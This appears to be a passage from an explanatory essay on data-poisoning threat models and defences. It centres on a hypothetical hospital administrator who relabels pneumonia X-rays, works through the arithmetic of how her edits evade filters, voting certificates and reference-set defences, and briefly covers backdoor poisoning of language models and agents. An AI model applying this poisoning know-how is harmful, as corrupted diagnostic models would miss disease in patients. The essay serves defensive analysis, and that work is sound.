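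Liao and colleagues also tried the data insider's method. They mislabelled one to five randomly chosen training records, retrained the model and checked whether it misclassified all of them. They ran 100 trials for each number of records. With one record, the attack succeeded in 5% of trials on the spam filter, 2% on a linear digit classifier and none on the neural network. With three or more records, it never succeeded. They conclude that changing a few labels is ineffective and changing many is easy to notice, so a careful attacker would target the parameters instead.

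This explains well why someone who can reach the parameters would choose them, but it doesn't show that relabelling fails for someone who can't. Five records are a tiny part of a training set of 60,000 digits, and thousands of similar images kept their correct labels. In the simplified example of the 400 portable scans, changing one label lowers the model's prediction for the group from 1 to 0.9975, which nobody would expect to matter. The administrator would change at least 201 labels. Someone might notice 201 changed diagnoses in an archive of 100,000, depending on who checks it.

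Altering the model also risks detection, because the vendor can compare the model file with a saved copy. The next retraining would replace the altered parameters but leave false diagnoses in the archive. Even an administrator who could reach the model might therefore prefer to edit the archive.

She might also learn the algorithm without accessing the model, perhaps from a product manual or a talkative engineer. Testers can allow for this by running the same attack twice, once with a guessed algorithm and once with the real one. In the FAIL experiments on malware, knowing the exact algorithm raised the attacker's success rate from about a third to a half, so the second test may well give the vendor a worse result without changing the overall conclusion.

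### Why not test only the worst case?

Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule against relying on secrecy, suggests that a hospital should assume the administrator knows the algorithm and should test only against white-box attackers.

The rule is sound advice for designers, because a vendor should not count on its algorithm staying secret. A grey-box test only estimates what a particular insider could do with what she knows today, so it does not justify keeping the algorithm secret.

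Many researchers test only the worst case. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 28 studies of attacks on machine learning in factories, power grids and other industrial systems. The table lists the attackers these studies considered.

| Attacker's knowledge | Share of studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| White-box only | 50% | 14 |
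| Black-box only | 21% | 6 |
| Grey-box only | 18% | 5 |
| More than one level | 11% | 3 |

(The review also describes one study's threat model as too unclear to label, although these groups already add up to 28, so one of the counts may be slightly off.)

Alsaidlani and colleagues treat white-box results as "theoretical upper bounds" on a system's vulnerability. Attackers can rarely see inside a working industrial model unless they have insider privileges, a leaked copy or physical access. In one study, an attack designed with full knowledge of a random forest reduced its accuracy from 0.98 to 0.38. Three other types of model still scored between 0.65 and 0.85 under the same attack.

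An upper bound can be far above what a less informed attacker achieves. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker at all three levels of knowledge on an industrial rig that mixes liquids. The attacker slightly delayed control signals to wear out the equipment without alerting the neural networks that monitored the system. Against the slower and stealthier version of the attack, five detectors caught 69–70% of the malicious activity from a black-box attacker, 28–37% from a grey-box attacker and at most 0.1% from a white-box attacker.

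The black-box figure is less reassuring than it looks, because about half of the detectors' alarms in that test were false. But an operator who saw only the white-box figure would conclude that the detectors were worthless against all attackers, even those who cannot learn how the detectors work.

A worst-case figure also gives a hospital little idea of which attack to expect. In a white-box test of poisoning, the tester might calculate the most damaging pixels for a set of forged scans. An administrator who doesn't know the algorithm is more likely to relabel genuine scans. A filter that removes strange-looking images could do well in the white-box test and miss every scan she relabels. A thorough tester would try relabelling too, but in practice testers run only a few attacks and may not think of crude ones like this.

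A white-box evasion test gives no upper bound on poisoning, and the review's section on poisoning discusses only three studies. We can therefore infer little from the high share of white-box studies about how well researchers have covered the worst case for a data insider.

A hospital has reasons to run both tests. The white-box test estimates how bad an attack could get, and the data-insider test helps the hospital decide which attacks to guard against first.

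### Is full access to the data too generous?

Many specialists would consider the administrator's access the least believable part of the threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the attacker could read a detector's training set and add records to it, and cut its accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. They call this scenario unrealistic because getting both kinds of access is "a daunting task even for expert adversaries". In their view, the most realistic attacker has no access to the training data at all.

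Alsaidlani and colleagues similarly find poisoning credible for industrial systems when many parties train a model together or when a model keeps learning from new data. They think researchers need a stronger justification for the attacker's access when one organisation trains a model on a central dataset and then deploys it, which is roughly how the hospital's vendor trains its model.

Both judgements are mostly about outsiders. Apruzzese and colleagues model an intruder who has taken over one or more computers on a network and would have to break into a well-protected server to reach the data. An administrator already has a login for that server, and access to the data is part of her job. The hospital can therefore check what her account permits instead of estimating how hard a break-in would be.

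The role of the vendor also differs. A company that sells intrusion detectors trains them on its own data, which a customer's staff can't reach. The hospital's vendor trains on the customer's data. Buying from a vendor therefore puts the training data out of reach in the network example and leaves it in the hands of the customer's administrator in the medical one. (An attacker who did reach a detector vendor's data could affect every customer, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out.)

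The objection is still partly right, because the administrator has full access to only one source of raw records, and she may need a colleague's approval for some changes.

Less access does not necessarily make an attacker harmless. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) considers someone who can add records but sees neither the training set nor the algorithm. This attacker knows only the general family of distributions that the genuine data come from. If ρ is the share of fake records, the learner sees the mixture

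(1 − ρ) p(z) + ρ q(z)

where p(z) describes how common a record z is among genuine data and q(z) how common it is among fakes. The attacker chooses q so that the mixture looks much the same whichever member of the family p happens to be.

An extreme example shows why this can work against any algorithm. Suppose half the records are fake and the learner wants the average of the genuine ones. The genuine records might centre on 1 and the fakes on 3, or the other way round. If both groups have the same spread, the two mixtures are identical, so no algorithm can tell which case it faces, however many records it sees. The safest answer is 2, which is wrong by 1 in either case.

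Beatson and colleagues proved limits of this kind on how accurately any learner can estimate an average or fit a linear regression under such attacks. Their results show that an attacker can harm learning without seeing the data or knowing f. But we can't infer from them how much damage a blind attacker could do to the vendor's model, because they cover the worst case for the learner on much simpler tasks than reading X-rays.

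The paper also criticises other researchers for assuming that attackers know the training set and the algorithm. It calls this assumption "often unrealistic" because it can require insider knowledge. For an actual insider, knowing the training set may be quite realistic.

### What to write down

Apruzzese and colleagues rate the attacker's power over five elements of the system instead of relying on a single label. Their list resembles the four dimensions of FAIL, but it separates reading from writing and adds feedback.

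| Element | Possible ratings | Most realistic intruder | Hospital administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, read or write | None | Read and write, for raw records |
| Feature set | No, partial or full knowledge | Partial | Partial |
| Detection model | No, partial or full knowledge | None | None |
| Oracle (feedback from the model) | None, limited or unlimited | None | None, unless she can see predictions |
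| Manipulation depth | Raw data or computed features | Raw data | Raw data |

The last row concerns where the attacker makes changes. Suppose a network detector uses the duration of each connection. An attacker who works on raw data has to make the connection last longer, while one who works on features can change the number directly. That requires control of the software that computes the number, so Apruzzese and colleagues consider attacks on features unrealistic. Similarly, the administrator can brighten a scan but can't directly alter the brightness figures that the vendor calculates from it.

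Feedback deserves its own row because it can replace other knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study of the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers had no access to the filter's training data and at first did not know its features or algorithm. But anyone with the browser could create a web page, open it and see whether the filter flagged it. By doing this repeatedly, the researchers worked out the algorithm, the parameters and the most important features, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. If the administrator could submit unlimited scans, she might soon work out the vendor's algorithm too.

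Bitton and colleagues divide the system more finely and list eleven kinds of access. Six concern data: the raw records, the processed training set, the labels, the validation set, a similar dataset from elsewhere, and the readings from a sensor such as a camera. The other five are access to the whole pipeline, the finished model, its past predictions, and two kinds of query, one that returns the model's confidence and one that returns only its answer.

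A separate list covers knowledge. An attacker may know everything, the exact model, the algorithm with its settings, the algorithm alone, the processed training data, the raw data, the general statistics of the data, or only the task. The administrator knows the last three of these eight. (Anyone who looks up the codes in the paper should be careful, because the numbering skips one entry and the descriptions of attacks often cite the wrong number.)

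By this account, she has more than enough knowledge for poisoning with a surrogate. Bitton and colleagues require write access, a general understanding of the task and the data, and a reference dataset for training the surrogate, but not knowledge of the algorithm. They also require some ability to query the finished model, which seems unnecessary here because the hospital's staff will send it new scans without her help.

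A specification for a data insider needs to separate raw data, labels and validation data, as Bitton and colleagues do, and to separate reading from writing, as Apruzzese and colleagues do. Neither scheme is enough alone, because Bitton and colleagues use "access" for both reading and writing, and Apruzzese and colleagues treat the training data as one thing.

### A specification for the hospital administrator

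The entries below describe one possible administrator. A real hospital would fill them in from its account permissions and its contract with the vendor.

| Component | Can she read it? | Can she write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and diagnoses in the archive | Yes, all 100,000 | Yes |
| Records that the vendor gets elsewhere | No | No |
| Processed training data | No | Only through the archive |
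| Training code and algorithm | No | No |
| Model parameters | No | Only through the archive |
| The vendor's test set | Not as such, but it consists of scans she has | Through the archive, because the vendor sets aside a random fifth of it |
| The vendor's predictions | No | No |
| Log of changes to the database | Yes | No |

These permissions do not specify how many records she changes, how quickly, or with what feedback. Papers often omit such limits. In its main text, *Baiting AI* defines a grey-box attacker as one with partial information about the defence, possibly including "public features or certain system details", which could describe almost anyone. An appendix gives exact limits instead, and the table compares them with a specification for the administrator.

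| | Hospital administrator | Grey-box attacker in *Baiting AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model miss pneumonia on portable scans | Wear out equipment and spoil the product without detection |
| Data | The real archive | Records of normal operation from a related process, with no labelled attacks |
| Knowledge of the model | The task and a guess at the type of model | The families of detector and their usual data preparation, but not their parameters, training data or alarm thresholds |
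| Permitted changes | Diagnoses, from pneumonia to healthy | Delays to signals, but no changes to their content |
| Size of each change | One label | Up to 150 milliseconds in a slow attack, 400 in an aggressive one |
| Number of changes | Five a week, 250 in total | Up to three signal channels in each control cycle, or two in simulated factories |
| Timing | 50 weeks, starting just after the vendor's yearly copy | While the plant is running |
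| Feedback | None | At most one unreliable alarm signal a second |
| Knowledge of defences | Knows about the database log, but not the vendor's filters | The detectors are the defence, so as above |

Both attackers are grey-box, but each knows something that the other has to guess. The industrial attacker can also learn from up to 3,600 alarm signals an hour, while the administrator could work for a year without learning whether the vendor had used any of her edits. The detection rates in *Baiting AI* therefore can't be used to estimate how successful she would be.

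The industrial specification is precise enough for another team to repeat the test. It limits each delay and the number of channels in a cycle, but not the length of the attack, which matters a lot for damage that builds up slowly. The specification also conflicts with other parts of the paper. The main text lists interference with set points, the target values that the controller tries to maintain, among the attacker's abilities, but the appendix forbids any change to values. The appendix also grants the grey-box attacker knowledge of the detector families, while a passage in the results describes the same attacker as starting with no knowledge of the detector. Researchers can avoid such conflicts by writing the limits down once, before the experiments, and referring to them everywhere else.

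Small changes to a specification can alter the result. In the simplified model of the portable scans, 250 false labels among 400 lower the prediction for the group from 1 to 0.375. Because the vendor copies the archive only once a year, it goes straight from a model that recognises pneumonia on these scans to one that doesn't. Suppose instead that the vendor copies the archive and retrains every 13 weeks, and everything else stays the same.

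| Copy taken after | False labels in the copy | Prediction for portable scans |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 65 | 0.84 |
| 26 weeks | 130 | 0.68 |
| 39 weeks | 195 | 0.51 |
| 52 weeks | 250 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first three models still classify these scans as pneumonia, so the administrator gets what she wants no sooner than before. The vendor also has three intermediate models whose scores for one group keep falling. But if she could read the vendor's predictions, she could tell from the first fall, after 13 weeks, that her edits were reaching the model.

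## Which defences work against someone who can edit the data?

A defence against the hospital administrator can fail if she can alter whatever it relies on. A filter that compares each diagnosis with others in the archive isn't much use if she can change those as well. If a doctor in another department has to approve every change, she needs that doctor's help or password to make one.

### Controlling and recording edits

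Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers require more than one person to authorise changes to a dataset, store the dataset where nobody can overwrite it, and keep a tamper-proof log of every change. Their advice is for the most advanced AI companies, but most of it would suit a hospital too.

| Control | What it relies on | How the administrator might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | A second person who looks at the scan | Borrow the second login, or find a colleague who approves without looking |
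| Signed versions of the archive | A signing key and old copies that she can't reach | Alter a record before anyone signs it |
| Change log | Storage that someone else runs | Use another person's account |
| Trusted validation set | Independent labels that she can't edit | Plant a backdoor, since the set won't contain the trigger |

Signed versions can reveal unapproved edits. Each night, a program outside the administrator's control uses a hash function to turn each record into a short string called a hash, then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Changing one word of a record changes its hash. The administrator can calculate the new hash herself, but she can't sign a new list without the key.

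If an administrator changes one diagnosis from pneumonia to healthy on a Tuesday, the record's hash that night will no longer match the one on Monday's list. The mismatch identifies the record, and a stored copy of Monday's archive contains the old diagnosis. The same check works if she edits records just before the vendor collects its copy and restores them afterwards. The vendor can hash the records it received and compare the hashes with the last list signed before her edits to find every record that differs.

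Most mismatches will be innocent, because radiologists correct their own diagnoses. If they correct 50 a week and she adds five false changes, hers are only 9% of the total, and a busy approver could easily approve them without checking. Counting the changes by machine and by direction helps. Five a week from pneumonia to healthy, all on portable scans, would stand out within a month or two.

Signed versions can't expose a record that was false when entered, because a matching hash means only that the record hasn't changed since the program signed it. If a technician files a pneumonia scan as healthy, the program signs the false diagnosis that night, and it passes every later comparison. Edits that the administrator made before the hospital introduced signing would pass too. The hospital could reduce this risk by having each radiologist's workstation sign the diagnosis before it reaches the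 database, but a dishonest radiologist could still sign a false one.

Somebody therefore has to reread some of the scans, and the chance of finding a false label depends heavily on which ones. Suppose the administrator has relabelled 250 of the 400 portable scans. If an outside radiologist rereads 100 scans chosen at random from the whole archive of 100,000, the chance of including any of the 250 is only 22%. If the radiologist instead rereads ten chosen at random from the 400 portable scans, the chance is over 99.9%. The hospital doesn't know which group she has targeted, but it could reread a few scans from every machine and every large group of patients.

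In their analysis of healthcare attacks, Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who alters old organ allocation records. They name data provenance, a record of where the historical data came from and who has changed it, as the main defence. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to log every transformation they apply to the data, so investigators can trace a problem to the step that caused it. They admit that many of these measures slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

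### Testing the model with data she can't reach

The vendor tests its model on a random fifth of the hospital's archive, which contains the administrator's false labels. A trusted validation set avoids this if independent radiologists label it and someone other than the administrator stores it. It also needs enough portable scans to reveal the attack. A random sample of 1,000 scans from the archive would contain about four of the 400 she targeted, and few evaluators would investigate four errors. Fifty portable scans with independently confirmed pneumonia would make the problem clear, because a model trained on her labels would miss most of them.

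Other models can also act as a check. Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY, a framework that runs several models on the same case and records where they disagree instead of combining their answers into one. For a pneumonia detector, they suggest comparing the current version with two earlier versions and with other vendors' products.

Abtahi and colleagues write that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases, so the hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree and then look for increases in particular groups of patients. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 scans a month, about four of which are portable scans showing pneumonia, and the models normally disagree on 40. If the new model starts to miss all four, the total rises to at most 44, which nobody would notice, but the models now disagree on every scan in that small group.

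Comparing models only works if they learned from different data. If three vendors trained different algorithms on the hospital's archive, their models would all learn from the same false diagnoses and might agree on the wrong answer. Comparing the vendor's model with its previous versions helps less if the administrator changes the data slowly. In the earlier example of retraining every 13 weeks, only the fourth model disagreed with its predecessors.

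Abtahi and colleagues call MEDLEY a conceptual framework that needs testing before clinical use. They haven't measured the cost of running several models, the number of false alarms or the burden on clinicians. Even a rather noisy detector could be useful, given their estimate that poisoning in healthcare commonly goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months.

### Filtering out poisoned records

Data cleaning is an attempt to find and remove poisoned records before training. In 2017, Biggio and Roli reasoned that poisoned records must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so defenders can treat them as outliers.

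In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that filters for unusual records can fail when an attacker coordinates the poisoned records. They tested five common filters, which removed records that were far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or unusual in a similar way. All five define what is normal using a dataset that already contains the poisoned records.

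One filter measures the distance from each record to its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single strange record is far from everything, so the filter removes it. If the attacker puts six strange records in the same place, each has five very close neighbours, and the filter keeps them all. Other filters use the average of a whole class. A few records barely shift that average, so the attacker can calculate where the cut-off will be and stay just inside it.

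Koh and colleagues raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, by adding 3% poisoned data. The data-cleaning filters stopped all the older attacks the researchers tried, none of which had been designed to avoid detection. The new attacks relied on knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and the experiments covered only linear classifiers. An insider who doesn't know the algorithm might do worse, but unlike this attacker she can relabel genuine records, a change that a filter looking only at the images will miss.

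A filter that compares each label with those of similar records has a better chance. Paracha's doctoral thesis, accepted in January 2026, covers the outlier-oriented attack and proposes a defence of this kind called SecureLearn. SecureLearn gives each record the most common label among its seven nearest neighbours, then removes outliers and trains the model on extra, slightly altered examples to make it more robust. It needs no trusted data or knowledge of the attack.

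Paracha tested SecureLearn on three small or medium-sized datasets with 10–20% of the data poisoned, and reports accuracy of at least 90% throughout. The table gives more detailed results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Recall here is the share of each digit's images that the model recognises, averaged over the ten digits.

| Model | Share of poison that SecureLearn detected | Recall after cleaning |
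|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 52–66% | 83–91% |
| Decision tree | 46–67% | 77–85% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 96–99% | 57–58% |
| Neural network | 52–66% | 97–98% |

The naive Bayes row seems to contradict the claim of 90% accuracy. This may be because the thesis appears to count each digit that the model correctly rules out as a correct answer. A model that gets 57% of images right makes 43 mistakes per 100 images, and each mistake is wrong about two of the ten digits. That is 86 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no judgements, or 91% "accuracy". It is also unclear why detection rates differ so much between models, since the relabelling happens before training and doesn't use the model. I would trust the exact figures less than the general finding that cleaning helps.

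The administrator can reach everything that SecureLearn relies on. Suppose she has relabelled 250 of the 400 portable scans at random, and the seven scans most similar to each portable scan are also portable. At least four of those seven will carry the false label about 76% of the time. SecureLearn would then leave about 300 of the 400 scans mislabelled, 50 more than she changed.

Cleaning would have worked well earlier in her campaign. After 13 weeks, it would have left about six of her 65 false labels. But cleaning the vendor's copy doesn't correct the hospital's archive, so she could keep adding false labels until they were in the majority. To stop her, the vendor would have to report the suspicious records to someone else at the hospital.

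### Filtering with verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give the filter a few examples that an expert has checked. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, the set of everyday objects and animals, they used 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two known to be poisoned. A neural network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The image's score is

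Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is larger for verified examples that are more similar to the image, and gⱼ is 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Against attacks on a single chosen picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. These attacks succeeded 15–100% of the time without a defence and at most 5% of the time with SAGE. Backdoors were harder to remove, and their success rate fell from around 90% to 13–46%, depending on the attack. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

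If the insider can edit the verified examples, a single edit could let through most of the poison that SAGE would have caught. Suppose a poisoned image is very similar to both verified poisons, which have a weight of 4 each, while the 20 clean examples have a combined weight of 2. The score is 8/10 = 0.8, so SAGE removes the image. If she changes one poison's mark to "clean", the score drops to 4/10 = 0.4 and the image stays in.

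Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows which examples the defender has verified, and they didn't test what happens if a poisoned example is marked as clean. In earlier work they cite, five other defences that rely on a clean reference set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing after a single bad image got into a set of 100. The hospital should therefore keep the list of verified scans, and copies of the scans themselves, in a system that the administrator can't write to.

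Finding two poisoned examples may be difficult. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector has to examine about 200 to find two. According to Han and colleagues, professional annotators in an earlier study missed over 86% of poisoned images that had been subtly altered but correctly labelled. At that miss rate, an inspector would have to examine more than 1,400 images to find two.

SAGE can also miss relabelled scans because it scores only the image, not the label. The administrator's 250 mislabelled portable scans look just like the 150 she left alone, so the filter would tend to keep both groups or discard both. Han and colleagues tested only attacks that altered images and left labels unchanged, and they warn that the method may do worse on medical images.

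### Filters for language models

Language models train on so much text that even a very accurate filter might not stop an outsider who can publish large numbers of web pages. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a training set of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and never removes a good one. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the training text.

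The same filter would be a much bigger obstacle to an insider who edits a small fine-tuning set. Boisvert and colleagues needed 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in their customer-service agents. To get that many past the filter, an insider would have to add 100,000, or 25 times the number of clean examples. But no filter is likely to be that accurate against poison designed to avoid it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the Phantom Transfer attack evades defences even when the defender knows what the attack is meant to do.

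### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filters can fail against unforeseen attacks. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer on a particular input will stay the same if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of training records. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by splitting the training data into parts, training a model on each, and combining their predictions by vote.

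The splitting rule has to depend only on the record itself. For example, Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and use the total to choose its part. Adding or deleting one record then affects only one part, and so at most one model's vote.

Suppose 51 models vote on a scan, 38 for pneumonia and 13 for healthy. The attacker does the most damage by making a model switch from pneumonia to healthy, which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. After r switches, the vote is 38 − r to 13 + r. Pneumonia still wins as long as

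38 − r > 13 + r

which means that r must be less than 12.5. Twelve changed votes leave pneumonia ahead by 26 to 25, while a thirteenth would reverse the result. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer survives

r = ⌊(a − b)/2⌋

changed votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie is possible and the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, subtract 1 from a − b first.)

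The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Even if she had the code, the parameters and the rule for splitting the data, 12 changed votes wouldn't be enough to change the outcome.

An edited record can use up two of the 12, because editing amounts to deleting one record and adding another, which may land in a different part. If the rule ignores the label, a relabelled scan stays in the same part and uses up only one. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who change only labels, in which every model trains on all the images but uses only the labels from its own part.

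| Dataset | Added or deleted images tolerated | Changed labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

These numbers apply to at least half of the test images in each dataset, and the rest have weaker guarantees or none. Images from a rare group, such as the portable scans, might well be among the rest, since each model is trained on few examples from that group. A later method, *Finite Aggregation* (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022), improves the guarantees by using each record in more than one model.

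### Why the guarantee lapses

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that voting methods assume the attacker has changed only a small share of the data. An administrator who can edit thousands of records breaks this assumption. If 51 models are each trained on a different part of the data and all agree, their answer is guaranteed to survive only 25 changed votes, but she can put false labels in all 51 parts.

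The vendor could train more models, but each would then have less data. To guarantee an answer against 250 changed labels, it would need at least 501 models that all agree. Each would learn from about 200 records and see fewer than one of the 400 targeted scans, on average. To withstand 5,000 changed labels, it would need 10,001 models with about ten records each, which is hopeless for reading X-rays. (Letting every model see all the images would help, but the labels would be just as scarce.)

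If there are N records and each model needs at least n of them to learn the task, there can be at most N/n models, so the guarantee from splitting and voting can't cover more than about N/(2n) changed votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better. If the conjecture is right, splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

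Once the administrator exceeds the limit, the attack may still fail, but its failure is no longer mathematically guaranteed. In the simplified example, her 250 false labels would probably win the vote. The 400 portable scans average about eight per part, and if she chose the 250 at random, about 70% of the models would be trained on more false labels than true ones for these scans.

A certificate calculated from poisoned data can also mislead the vendor. If the insider relabels all 400 scans, all 51 models might vote "healthy", and the vendor would calculate that this answer can survive 25 changed votes. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't cover the clean archive, which is 400 changes away, so it can't show what the models would have learned from the true labels.

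Certificates therefore work best alongside access controls. If signed versions of the data show that only ten labels have changed since independent radiologists checked a copy, a guarantee against 12 changed labels covers those changes. Without a limit on how many labels could have changed, nobody knows whether the guarantee covers them all.

### Exact certification

The voting guarantee is often pessimistic, because it assumes that one bad record can always change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the worst possible attack. They write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it produces an attack within the chosen limit and proves that no other attack within that limit would do more damage.

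This solves the two nested problems from the discussion of poisoning, assuming the attacker knows everything about the training. The vendor doesn't have to split its data or change how it trains its model. But the result holds only for one random starting point and one order of training records, so changing either requires a new calculation.

So far, the method works only on very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training records, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. With 100 records, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five records out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For six or more, the solver still gave a valid limit on the damage, but that limit might be higher than any real attack could reach.

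The hospital's archive has 1,000 times as many records, and the vendor may use a neural network with millions of parameters. The vendor can't yet use exact certification to find out what 250 false labels would do. Exact certification could help check faster, approximate methods on small examples. Existing approximate methods gave no useful guarantee on the small datasets in these experiments.

### Is it worth hiding the algorithm?

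Keeping the learning algorithm secret would make some attacks less efficient, as the experiments on wrongly guessed algorithms showed. But false diagnoses and conspicuous backdoor triggers can work even if the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. A second approver, a signed archive and an independent validation set work equally well whether or not the administrator knows what kind of model the vendor uses.

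Hiding the filters is easier to justify. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attackers who don't understand a developer's filters will find it harder to design poison that gets through. Experiments by Koh and colleagues support this, since only the attacks designed around the filters succeeded. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no single employee knows every filter, though they warn that this slows people down and may produce worse filters. They also recommend planting records that the filters should catch, to check that nobody has tampered with the filters. A hospital could plant a few mislabelled scans, as long as someone removes them before training.

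The vendor's filters may not stay secret for long, because staff change jobs and an insider may be able to work out the rules from which of her records the vendor rejects. If the hospital can add only one new measure, requiring a second person to approve changes to old diagnoses will probably protect it more than asking the vendor to keep its algorithm confidential.
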